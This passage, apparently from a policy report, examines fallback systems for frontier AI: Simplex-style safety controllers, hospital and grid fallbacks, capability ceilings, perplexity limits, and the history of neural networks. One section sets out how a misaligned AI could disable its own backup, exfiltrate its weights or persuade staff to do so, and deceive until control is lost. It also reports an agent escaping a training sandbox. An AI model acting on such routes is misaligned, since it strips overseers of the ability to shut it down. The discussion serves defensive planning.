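stopping distance = speed² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres.

The decision module checks every half-second. In that time the main controller could, at worst, accelerate at 3 metres per second squared. The car would then cover 10.4 metres, reach 21.5 metres a second and need another 46.2 metres to stop. The backup must therefore take over whenever the wall is less than 56.6 metres away.

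| Distance to the wall | Can the car stop now? | Could it stop after the worst half-second? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 m | Yes | Yes | The main controller continues |
| 50 m | Yes | No | The backup brakes |
| 35 m | No | No | The car hits the wall |

The calculation uses only the limits of the engine and brakes, so the main controller could be a neural network that nobody understands. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verifying the safety mechanism gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex.

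But someone has to know where the recovery region ends. If rain halves the braking force, a car that starts braking 56.6 metres from the wall hits it at nearly 11 metres a second. If the designer always allowed for rain, the backup would take over at 103 metres and brake needlessly on every dry day. Engineers are still working on this trade-off. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) treats the description of the recovery region as the main constraint on safe switching.

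### An airliner and a fighter jet

According to Sha, the Boeing 777 has two sets of control software. Boeing developed the normal controller specially for the 777, and it performs well over a wide range of conditions. The secondary controller uses control laws from the older Boeing 747, which engineers had used for more than 25 years and understood well. The normal controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

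The pilot is often the main controller on an F-16. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024) reports that flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground accounts for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) compares the aircraft's predicted path with a digital map of the terrain. It intervenes only at the last moment, rolling the wings level and pulling up.

Hobbs and colleagues describe a case from May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted over the radio three times for the student to recover. Auto GCAS pulled the jet out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

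Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014. This is the manufacturer's count, and it leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. Still, each rescue is strong evidence that a system with almost none of a pilot's abilities can save a pilot's life.

A backup controller can't help much if it relies on the same bad information as the main one. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Understanding and Managing Complexity Risk* describes a Malaysia Airlines 777 on which faulty software reported the wrong speed and acceleration. The flight computers responded by sending the aircraft on a 3,000-foot roller-coaster ride. Even a simple, well-tested backup could have made the same mistake if it had received the same figures.

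A backup can also be complex. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) lets an unverified neural network serve as the backup. Before each step, software checks whether the backup's plan from that point would end safely. If not, the aircraft follows the last plan that passed. In simulations, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16s even though the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. The safety comes from the check, which works because software can predict where an F-16 will be in a few seconds.

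### When a weaker system is a real hedge

These cases suggest four conditions for a fallback that is much less capable than the system it replaces:

- The essential task is narrower than the full task. Auto GCAS can't fly a mission, but it only has to miss the ground.
- A safe state exists, and the backup can reach it in time. For the F-16, this is a climb with the wings level, which gives the pilot time to wake up.
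- The failing system can't block the switch or damage the backup. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller, so a crash of the operating system they share could disable both. Sha suggested building the simple controller into a separate chip.
- Somebody keeps the backup in working order. The Air Force has technicians who service Auto GCAS components, as U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows.

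Even when they are met, the main system's quality still matters. Hobbs and colleagues warn that a backup should add to people's confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

### What essential services would run on

A government could make companies withdraw frontier models that are already in use. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for governments to block or reverse the release of frontier models that fail safety standards. The US order of June 2026, which took two Anthropic models offline for about two weeks, showed how little warning customers might get.

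Companies may also stop voluntarily. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026 after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. A hospital that uses a released model could keep using it during a training pause, but not after a recall.

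Suppose AI agents in a hospital process 2,000 prescriptions a day, 400 of them urgent. If the pharmacists can process 500 by hand, the hospital has a fallback, because they can fill all the urgent prescriptions even though they can do only a quarter of the total work. Now suppose the hospital cuts staff to save money, and the remaining pharmacists can process only 300. Each day without the agents, 100 urgent prescriptions would go unfilled. The hospital has lost its hedge, and nobody may notice until the agents are unavailable.

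Some services can pause safely, as when a train stops or a bank delays new loans. A power grid can't pause because it has to match supply to demand every second, but grids ran on ordinary control software and human operators long before frontier AI existed. If power companies keep that older system and use AI only to improve on it, losing the AI makes electricity more expensive but doesn't cause a blackout. They may have no fallback if they let AI replace the older system.

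Defending computer networks is different because the fallback has to do the whole job. If a law withdraws frontier models but criminals keep copies of powerful open ones, defenders will have weaker tools than their attackers. In contests like this, a fallback has to improve as attackers' AI does.

### When the failing system resists

In principle, Simplex works even if the main controller is hostile. Hobbs and colleagues' guarantee holds for any main controller whose commands all pass through the safety mechanism. Some engineers have used the design against deliberate attacks. *A Container-based DoS Attack-Resilient Control Framework for Real-Time UAV Systems* (2018) describes a drone whose decision module switches to a simple safety controller when a fault or an attack pushes the drone outside safe limits.

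A drone's controller can do little except run the motors. A general-purpose agent might have access to email, other computers and the software that monitors it, which it could use to get around the switch. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020) notes that the pilot can override Auto GCAS. That makes sense for a pilot who wants to survive, but a misaligned AI system with the same power could disable its own backup.

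A recovery region for such a system would be the set of situations in which people can still shut it down and repair the damage. A system that has copied its weights to computers nobody can find is outside that region, like the car two feet from the wall, even if it has done no harm yet. A fallback could then keep the hospital open but could not remove the copies.

Engineers can enlarge the region in advance. Suppose a model's weights take up 2 terabytes. Copying them over a connection that carries 2 gigabytes a second takes about 17 minutes, which is too fast if the operators need an hour to react. If the data centre limits all outgoing traffic to 1 megabyte a second, the copy takes 23 days. The limit works only if the model can't change it, and it doesn't stop a model from persuading an employee to carry the weights out.

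It is also much harder to tell how close people are to losing control of an AI system. An aircraft's computer can measure altitude and speed, but no instrument measures this, and a deceptive system could behave well until it was too late to regain control. So against a frontier system that actively resists, a fallback helps only if people have built the limits beforehand and switch to it early.

### Older models, ordinary software and trained people

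If frontier models became unavailable, most users would first try an older or smaller language model. The Boeing 777 is a precedent, because its backup flight controller used an older design for the same job, which engineers trusted because they knew it well.

An older language model also has practical advantages. It can do most of the same tasks in the same format, and its users already know many of its mistakes. If a developer has published its weights, a hospital can run it on its own computers, so no company or foreign government can switch it off.

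But the comparison with Boeing makes an older AI model look like a better backup than it is. A control law is a set of equations that engineers can analyse, while nobody can state the conditions under which even a small language model will behave safely. Many AI models also go out of use within a few years, long before they have a record like the 747's. And an older model may have the same flaw that caused the newer one to be withdrawn, since language models tend to make the same mistakes and are often trained with the same methods.

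The other alternative is to fall back on ordinary software and trained people. They don't share a language model's hidden flaws, unless the model wrote the software or the people have learned to copy its answers. But people are slow, and a hospital has to pay them to keep practising work that a machine normally does.

| What happens | An older language model | Ordinary software and trained people | What a different paradigm adds |
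|---|---|---|---|
| One company withdraws its newest model | Usually good enough | Slower but workable | Very little |
| A law bans every model above some level of capability | Good enough if it is below the level | Slower but workable | Little, since the same law would probably apply to it |
| Researchers find a dangerous flaw in language models of every age | May have the flaw too | Good enough for simple tasks | A lot, if it lacks the flaw and can do the harder tasks |
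| A hostile AI system spreads across the internet | May be open to the same attacks | Keeps isolated services going | Some protection, if it is harder to break into |

A different paradigm therefore matters as a fallback mainly in the third case, where the work is too complicated for ordinary software and too much for the available staff. Reading thousands of medical scans a day might be an example. A specialised image model trained on confirmed diagnoses rather than text could take over, even if it couldn't hold a conversation. An alternative is less likely to manage emergency calls in 30 languages, because that takes much of the general ability that only language models now have.

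The alternative also has to be in place before the flaw appears. If a hospital needs a year to test and install the image model, it has no fallback for that year. This is a good reason to fund specialised systems for a few essential tasks, but a much weaker reason to fund a general-purpose rival.

### A slower or capped frontier

In late 2026, leaders of two frontier companies proposed limits that would make it easier for an alternative to catch up. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for companies to slow down so that safety work could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejected a general pause but proposed legislation that includes a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors.

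The legislation would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model could help build the next one. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for now and has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

On 30 November, OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, proposed limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Under OpenAI's proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, the limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin notes that the proposal doesn't say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it or what would happen if a company broke it.

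A ceiling would help a lagging paradigm much more than a delay would. Suppose a new generation of frontier models appears every six months, and an alternative is four generations behind but improves just as quickly, so it never catches up. If a law stretched the gap between frontier generations from six months to nine, the alternative would catch up in six years. If the law instead capped models at the frontier's current level, it would catch up in two. This example overstates how much a delay would help, because Amodei's waiting period would leave companies free to improve their models in other ways.

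Under a ceiling, customers who chose the safer system would also give up less, since no company could sell them anything better. This is the most favourable situation for a substitute. But investors back unusual paradigms in the hope of overtaking everyone else, and a ceiling would limit what they could gain by doing so, so governments would probably have to pay for more of the research. A temporary ceiling might also end before the alternative was ready.

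### A yardstick made for language models

A ceiling needs a measure of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to each possible next token. Then

log-perplexity = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the token that came next).

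In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.7 (lower is better). At 0.69, the model is on average about as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

The measure has problems even among language models. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1 in 16, for a score of 2.77. If another company's model splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, the probability of the whole word is the same, but the score is 1.39. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so a simple comparison would make Anthropic's look closer to any limit. Dividing by the number of characters instead would remove most of this distortion.

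A more serious problem is that perplexity covers only pretraining and so, as Kaplan (2026) emphasises in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, leaves out reinforcement learning. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's scores hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. Scores have since improved quickly. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that log-perplexity has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025.

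The measure may not work at all for other paradigms. OpenAI calculated its scores on text from its own codebase. A world model that predicts summaries of video gives no probability for the next token of a program, so it has no score. A system that learned by acting in the world, as Sutton proposes, might become dangerous without predicting text well. Scientist AI is an exception because its designers want it to be able to give the probability of any next word.

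Pachocki wants the limits to depend on other measurements too. They would need to, because a ceiling based on perplexity alone would give companies a reason to move to paradigms that perplexity can't measure, and money would go to those paradigms whether or not they were safer. Regulators could avoid this by testing systems for abilities such as breaking into computers or carrying out AI research, regardless of how the systems were built.

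## Neural networks before 2012: a trailing approach that took over

A lagging paradigm can overtake the leaders even when no law slows them down, as neural networks did. From the late 1990s until 2012, most AI researchers considered neural networks outdated. A small group kept working on them with modest funding, and neural networks then took over the field within a few years. This is the most encouraging precedent for funding a reserve, an approach that people keep alive in case they need it later.

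### How neural networks fell behind

Neural networks had already gone out of fashion once. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with only one layer of adjustable weights could recognise a very limited range of patterns. Networks with more layers could do better, but nobody had a good way to train them. In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularised a training method called backpropagation. It works backwards through the layers from the error in the network's output, calculating how a small change to each weight would affect that error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error.

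At Bell Labs, Yann LeCun used backpropagation to train neural networks to read handwriting, and at one point his system read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*. But the networks did badly on larger and more complicated images. By 2008 many researchers had moved on to support vector machines, which sort examples into two classes by finding the boundary that leaves the widest gap between them. A computer can reliably find the best boundary, and the method works well with few examples. Neural networks needed more data and more tuning, and their results were less predictable.

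On some tasks, neural networks were barely behind. In 2002, a support vector machine reached an error rate of 0.56% on the standard handwritten-digit dataset, compared with about 0.7% for LeCun's best networks of 1998. The following year, a Microsoft team got a neural network down to 0.4%. The networks' reputation had fallen further than their performance. In Deep Dojo's history of the field, Yoshua Bengio recalled having to "twist my students' arms" to get them to work on neural networks. The students were afraid that reviewers would reject their papers because of the subject, and reviewers quite often did.

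### About a million dollars a year

In 2004 about 15 researchers, including computer scientists, biologists and engineers, met in Vancouver to ask the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) for money. CIFAR is a nonprofit funded mostly by governments. Mel Silverman, the physician who advised CIFAR on which programmes to back, persuaded it to provide about $10 million (presumably Canadian) over ten years.

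The programme was called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Its members wanted to find out how the brain learns to interpret what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways, according to *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* (Sandusky, 2024). Hinton led it for ten years. Bengio and LeCun were early members, and the three shared the 2018 Turing Award. Andrew Ng, Max Welling and Ruslan Salakhutdinov also joined. The programme's first summer school, in 2005, had 28 students.

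CIFAR renewed its neural network programme, now called Learning in Machines & Brains, in 2008, 2014, 2019 and 2025 (CIFAR, *Learning in Machines & Brains*). The programme never became expensive. An evaluation by Canada's innovation department (ISED, 2022) put its spending at no more than C$1.25 million in any year from 2016 to 2021, when neural networks were already the basis of a large industry.

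The C$10 million was only part of what it cost to keep neural network research going. CIFAR mainly pays for researchers to meet and work together, while universities and Canada's research councils pay for most of the salaries and equipment. The full cost was probably several times higher, though still tiny compared with what AI companies spend today.

It also isn't clear how much would have been lost without CIFAR. When ISED surveyed researchers in all of CIFAR's programmes, 24% said their work would not have happened without its funding. Another 63% said it might have happened anyway, but with less scope, lower quality or worse timing. The respondents had an interest in praising their funder, and only 30% of those asked replied. Some of the work on neural networks also took place elsewhere. Communications of the ACM's *Between the Booms* names Jürgen Schmidhuber's group in Switzerland among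 those that kept developing them, and by 2011 that group was already winning image-recognition contests with networks trained on graphics processors. Neural networks would very probably have survived without CIFAR, but the breakthrough might have come later, with fewer people ready to use it.

### What changed in 2012

Fei-Fei Li started building ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, at Princeton in 2007. It grew to 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories. From 2010 Li ran an annual contest on a smaller version with 1,000 categories. A program could make five guesses about each photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. Support vector machines won in 2010 and 2011, with only slightly lower error in the second year.

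In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students in Toronto, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered the ImageNet competition with a neural network now known as AlexNet. Their entry averaged the answers of seven networks and had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. Even one network alone had an error of about 18%. Training one took five to six days on two Nvidia GTX 580s, gaming graphics cards that sold for about $500 each.

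AlexNet was a convolutional network, a design that LeCun had developed more than 20 years earlier. The main difference was its size.

| | LeCun's 1998 network | AlexNet, 2012 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 7 | 8 |
| Adjustable weights | 60,000 | 60 million |
| Training images | 60,000 small pictures of digits | 1.2 million photographs |
| Training time | 2 to 3 days on one ordinary processor | 5 to 6 days on two graphics processors |

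Li's team got the photographs labeled through another company's service, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which let them hire people all over the world for small online jobs. Understanding AI reports that the team first planned to have students do the labeling and calculated that this would take more than 18 years. Mechanical Turk cut the time to two years.

The computing power came from graphics processors built for video games, which have hundreds of small units that draw different parts of the screen at once. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, software that let programmers use these units for other calculations, such as weather simulation. Few customers wanted it, and by the end of 2008 Nvidia's share price had fallen by 70%. But backpropagation also divides into small calculations that can run at once, and graphics processors trained AlexNet hundreds of times faster than an ordinary processor would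 have.

*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2017, a reprint of their original paper) also describes new techniques. One was a unit that outputs zero for a negative input and passes a positive one through unchanged. The output of older units levelled off when their input was large, which left backpropagation with almost no signal and made training slow. Another was "dropout", which switches off a random half of the units in some layers at every training step, making it harder for a network to memorise its examples. Both techniques owed a great deal to Hinton's laboratory, so the people whom CIFAR had supported contributed more than faith in an old idea. But LeCun, in Deep Dojo, credits lots of data and "very large networks running on very fast computers".

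### What modest funding could prepare

CIFAR could not have paid for the computing power and data that neural networks lacked. Nvidia was spending billions on CUDA, and neither its chief executive, Jensen Huang, nor Li had neural networks in mind when they started their projects. CIFAR's money helped ensure that some researchers were ready to use the results. Hinton's group was training a speech-recognition network with CUDA by 2009, three years before AlexNet. Hinton then told a thousand researchers to buy Nvidia's cards and asked the company for a free one, but it refused.

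An approach kept in reserve today would have one advantage, because the computing power already exists. If frontier progress stalled and companies cut back their training runs, many chips could become available cheaply. An alternative that ran well on them could use hardware the AI industry had already paid for, much as neural networks used chips that gamers had paid to develop. But approaches that run badly on these chips, like the capsule networks Hooker describes, would still lack suitable hardware. Someone choosing which approaches to keep in reserve should therefore find out early how well each runs on ordinary AI chips, and pay for better software where that would fix the problem.

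Small sums are less useful if the reserve has to be ready at short notice. AlexNet came eight years after the CIFAR programme began and 26 years after the backpropagation paper. A reserve at the stage neural networks had reached in 2004 would not help a hospital that had to stop using language models next month.

### The winner became the new monoculture

In their 2015 review of deep learning, LeCun, Bengio and Hinton wrote that AlexNet almost halved the error rate for recognising objects and led computer vision researchers to adopt neural networks rapidly. Within two years, nearly all the leading entries in the ImageNet contest used them. Google paid $44 million for the small company that Hinton and two of his students had set up.

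Neural networks also had weaknesses. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too slight for a person to notice could make AlexNet label a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich. The same altered pictures often fooled other networks, including some trained on different data. Some older methods turned out to have comparable weaknesses, but after the switch to neural networks, many more systems had the same one.

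Developers also found it harder to see why a system had made a mistake. Communications of the ACM contrasts learned weights, which don't correspond to particular pieces of knowledge, with the Bayesian networks of the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A Bayesian network links beliefs that people can read and updates their probabilities as evidence arrives, so it can support a conclusion by showing the chain of beliefs that led to it.

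AI research had been more diverse when it was unfashionable. After the boom of the 1980s collapsed, researchers lost faith in the leading approaches and tried robots that copied insects, programs that evolved, and several kinds of statistics. Then one approach succeeded and drew people and money away from the others, as a successful trailing approach can be expected to do. Once a trailing approach becomes the frontier, everyone is exposed to its failures, and anyone who still wants a hedge has to start funding the approaches it displaced.

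### The approaches that nobody revived

Neural networks are a famous case because they succeeded. People rarely write histories of approaches that lagged and never recovered, so a funder who learns from famous cases will overestimate a trailing approach's chance of success.

According to Communications of the ACM, a 1996 textbook by the philosopher Andy Clark presented symbols and rules, neural networks, and artificial life as the three main approaches to AI. Clark defined artificial life broadly enough to include insect-like robots and evolving programs. One of its exciting results was Tierra, a system in which small programs copied themselves, mutated and competed for a computer's time and memory. Its creator, the ecologist Tom Ray, reported that the programs evolved in the same patterns as biological populations. But artificial life faded as a general approach to intelligence, and it is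 hard to see how a programme like CIFAR's would have made it the basis of today's AI.

Projects with larger budgets have failed too. Japan's Fifth Generation project spent several hundred million dollars from 1982 to 1992 on computers designed for logical reasoning, and ordinary computers overtook them.

CIFAR also funded many programmes instead of relying on picking the winner. It supported 18 between 2016 and 2021, on subjects from yeast genes to successful societies, and the one on neural networks received about 7% of the money. Whether this kind of funding pays depends on the whole portfolio. If 20 neglected approaches each cost C$10 million and only one succeeds, the success has cost C$200 million. Neural networks would still have been an extraordinary bargain at that price, but nobody knows whether the true success rate is one in 20 or one in 500.

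### Why an economist would back several approaches

In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Economics of Parallel Research and Development Efforts* (1961), the economist Richard Nelson explained why it can be cheaper to start several rival designs and drop all but the best than to choose one on paper. Early estimates of how well a design will work are often badly wrong, but they improve quickly once engineers start building.

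Suppose a government needs a machine, and each possible design would cost between €1 billion and €3 billion to complete, with all figures in that range equally likely. A €60 million trial of a design reveals its true figure. Choosing one design without a trial costs €2 billion on average. Trying two and completing the cheaper one costs an average of €1.79 billion, including the trials, and trying five lowers the average to €1.63 billion. Beyond five, extra trials cost more than they save. If each trial cost €200 million instead, the government would do better to choose one design without any trials.

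Parallel research is worthwhile when early trials are cheap, they reveal a lot, and the designs differ enough that one may work when another fails. Trials of neural networks were cheap throughout the 2000s but didn't reveal much, because a trial on 2004 hardware couldn't show how the networks would perform on 2012 hardware. A funder who had dropped the worst-performing approaches after a fair comparison in 2008 might well have dropped neural networks.

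Nelson's argument applies even to a single company with plenty of money. Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) gives a reason why competing companies will support too little diversity. In Acemoglu's model, customers want one technology now and will want an alternative at some unknown date in the future. The mechanism works as follows:

1. A firm can do research on either technology. If it improves the current one, it can sell the result immediately. If it improves the alternative, it can sell nothing until demand shifts.
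2. Each improvement builds on the best version so far.
3. A firm profits from its improvement only until somebody produces a better one.
4. A firm that improves the alternative early may therefore lose its position to a later inventor before the shift arrives, or soon after it.
5. The later inventor's version is better because of the earlier work, so society keeps the benefit, but the first firm isn't paid for it.

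Firms respond by concentrating on the current technology, and when demand shifts, the alternative is less advanced than it could have been. A planner who counted all the benefits would spread research more widely and get faster growth.

Some invented numbers show how large the effect could be. Say that the shift in demand comes on average once in 20 years, and that a rival overtakes an improvement on average once in five. The chance that the shift comes first is

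(1/20) / (1/20 + 1/5) = 20%.

Four times out of five, the inventor would earn nothing from an improvement that everybody later used. The risk from rivals is smaller when hardly anyone else is working on the idea, but then the patent can expire before the idea is widely used. Bell Labs patented convolutional networks around 1990, and the patents expired in 2007, five years before AlexNet.

For AI safety, the shift in demand might come from an accident that leads customers or regulators to insist on a different kind of system. The research needed to meet that demand would have to begin before anyone would pay for its results.

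Acemoglu identifies differences among researchers as a partial remedy. Some have unusual skills or beliefs and will work on the alternative even when another project is more profitable. Hinton, who worked on neural networks through two periods when they were out of favour, is a strong example. A funder can make such people more common by offering them careers, which costs far less than paying companies to change course.

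### How long catching up takes

AlexNet overtook the leading approach, support vector machines, which had barely improved between 2010 and 2011. An alternative to today's frontier has to catch up with a paradigm that is improving quickly. The following formula, which is this report's own illustration, assumes that both paradigms improve at steady rates, though real ones seldom do.

Let the frontier's capability double every d months and the alternative's every e months, and let the alternative start g doublings behind. After t months the frontier has doubled t/d times and the alternative t/e times. They are equal when the alternative has made up g extra doublings:

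t/e − t/d = g, so t = g × d × e / (d − e).

METR's latest figure for d, based on time horizons, is 3.6 months. An alternative six doublings behind would manage tasks of about 25 minutes when the frontier manages tasks of 27 hours.

| Alternative's doubling time | Time to reach parity |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months or longer | Never |
| 3.5 months | 63 years |
| 3.0 months | 108 months (9 years) |
| 2.4 months | 43 months |
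| 1.8 months | About 22 months |

An alternative that improves only slightly faster than the frontier is hardly better off than one that never catches up. Even the nine-year figure is not believable as a forecast, because by then the length of the tasks frontier models can complete would have doubled 30 times, to 29 billion hours of human work. One of the two trends would have broken long before that. In practice, an alternative catches up if it improves about twice as fast as the frontier for a couple of years, or if the frontier slows down.

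A trailing approach might also improve suddenly, as neural networks did. They looked mediocre in image contests until they had enough data and computation, and then won by 11 percentage points. A jump like that would make the formula useless, but it would also be very hard to predict, so nobody can plan on one happening at the right moment.

### Insurance against a stall

If frontier progress stops, d becomes infinite and the formula reduces to g × e. The alternative that doubled every 3.6 months, which could never catch up while the frontier was advancing, would catch up in 22 months, and one that doubled once a year would need six years. A reserve is therefore much better insurance against a stall than against a sudden disaster, because during a stall it has time to catch up.

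The value of this insurance depends on how likely a stall is. In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. Of the respondents, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across the full range of mental work.

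Since then, time horizons have kept lengthening and AI systems have proved famous conjectures, which counts against the idea that the paradigm was about to run out. The respondents could still be right in a narrow sense, because they were asked about scaling, and developers have also improved their training methods, especially reinforcement learning. But a funder of alternatives needs to know whether the whole paradigm will stall, including everything its developers can add to it, and the case for that looks considerably weaker than it did in 2025.

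A stall is still possible. Models still do worse on work whose answers are hard to check, and training on checkable tasks may not fix that. A chance of, say, one in ten would justify a few hundred million dollars of research if the reward were decades of further progress.

People who worry about catastrophe may not want this insurance, though. They would welcome a stall because it would give them time to make existing systems safe. A reserve that restarted rapid progress would cut that time short and introduce a kind of AI that safety researchers knew less well. The hedge is mostly economic, since it protects against a loss to people who want more capable AI. It is a safety measure only if the reserve is also safer than what it replaces.

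### AI systems as researchers

CIFAR's programme helped sustain a few dozen researchers who understood neural networks. AI agents can now do part of a researcher's work, including writing code, running experiments and reading the literature. A small team with an unfashionable idea might therefore develop it much faster than Hinton's group could.

However, the frontier laboratories can use the same agents. If AI help doubled the speed of both paradigms, d, e and the time to parity would all halve, so the 108 months in the table would become 54. An alternative that wasn't already gaining on the frontier still wouldn't be.

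Uneven help matters much more. If researchers working on the alternative with the 3.0-month doubling time became twice as fast, and the frontier's researchers only one and a half times as fast, the alternative would catch up in 24 months instead of 108. If the two speed-ups were swapped, it would never catch up.

There are good reasons to expect the frontier to benefit more from AI help with research. The leading companies can use their best models before anybody else, and they own the chips needed to test the models' suggestions. The models were also trained on thousands of papers about transformers and very few about anything unusual, so their suggestions for a new architecture are likely to be worse. As ideas and code become easier to produce, experiments become the bottleneck, and the richest laboratories can run the most of them.

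But a neglected approach may have easier discoveries left, because few people have looked for them. And one of its biggest handicaps, poor software for running it on standard chips, is a kind of problem AI agents handle well. A computer can check that a rewritten program gives the same results as the original and measure how much faster it runs, so an agent can try thousands of versions without a person judging each. If capsule networks had appeared in 2026, their inventors might have had efficient code for them within weeks. Better code wouldn't change the design of the chips, but it could remove some of the disadvantage.

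AI agents would probably help most in the early stages. Turning an idea into a convincing prototype takes a modest amount of computing and skilled work, which agents make cheaper. For the prototype to rival frontier models, it would still need an enormous training run, even if agents made that run more efficient. Agents could thus give funders many more promising approaches to hold in reserve, but none would have the computing needed to take over.

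AI agents may also change how funders should preserve trailing approaches. In 2004 the only reliable way to preserve an approach was to pay people to keep working on it, since much of what they knew was not written down. If agents can resume an abandoned line of research from good records, a funder could preserve many approaches at very low cost by paying for complete code, data and accounts of failed experiments. Researchers rarely publish their failures, so these records mostly don't exist yet for today's trailing approaches.
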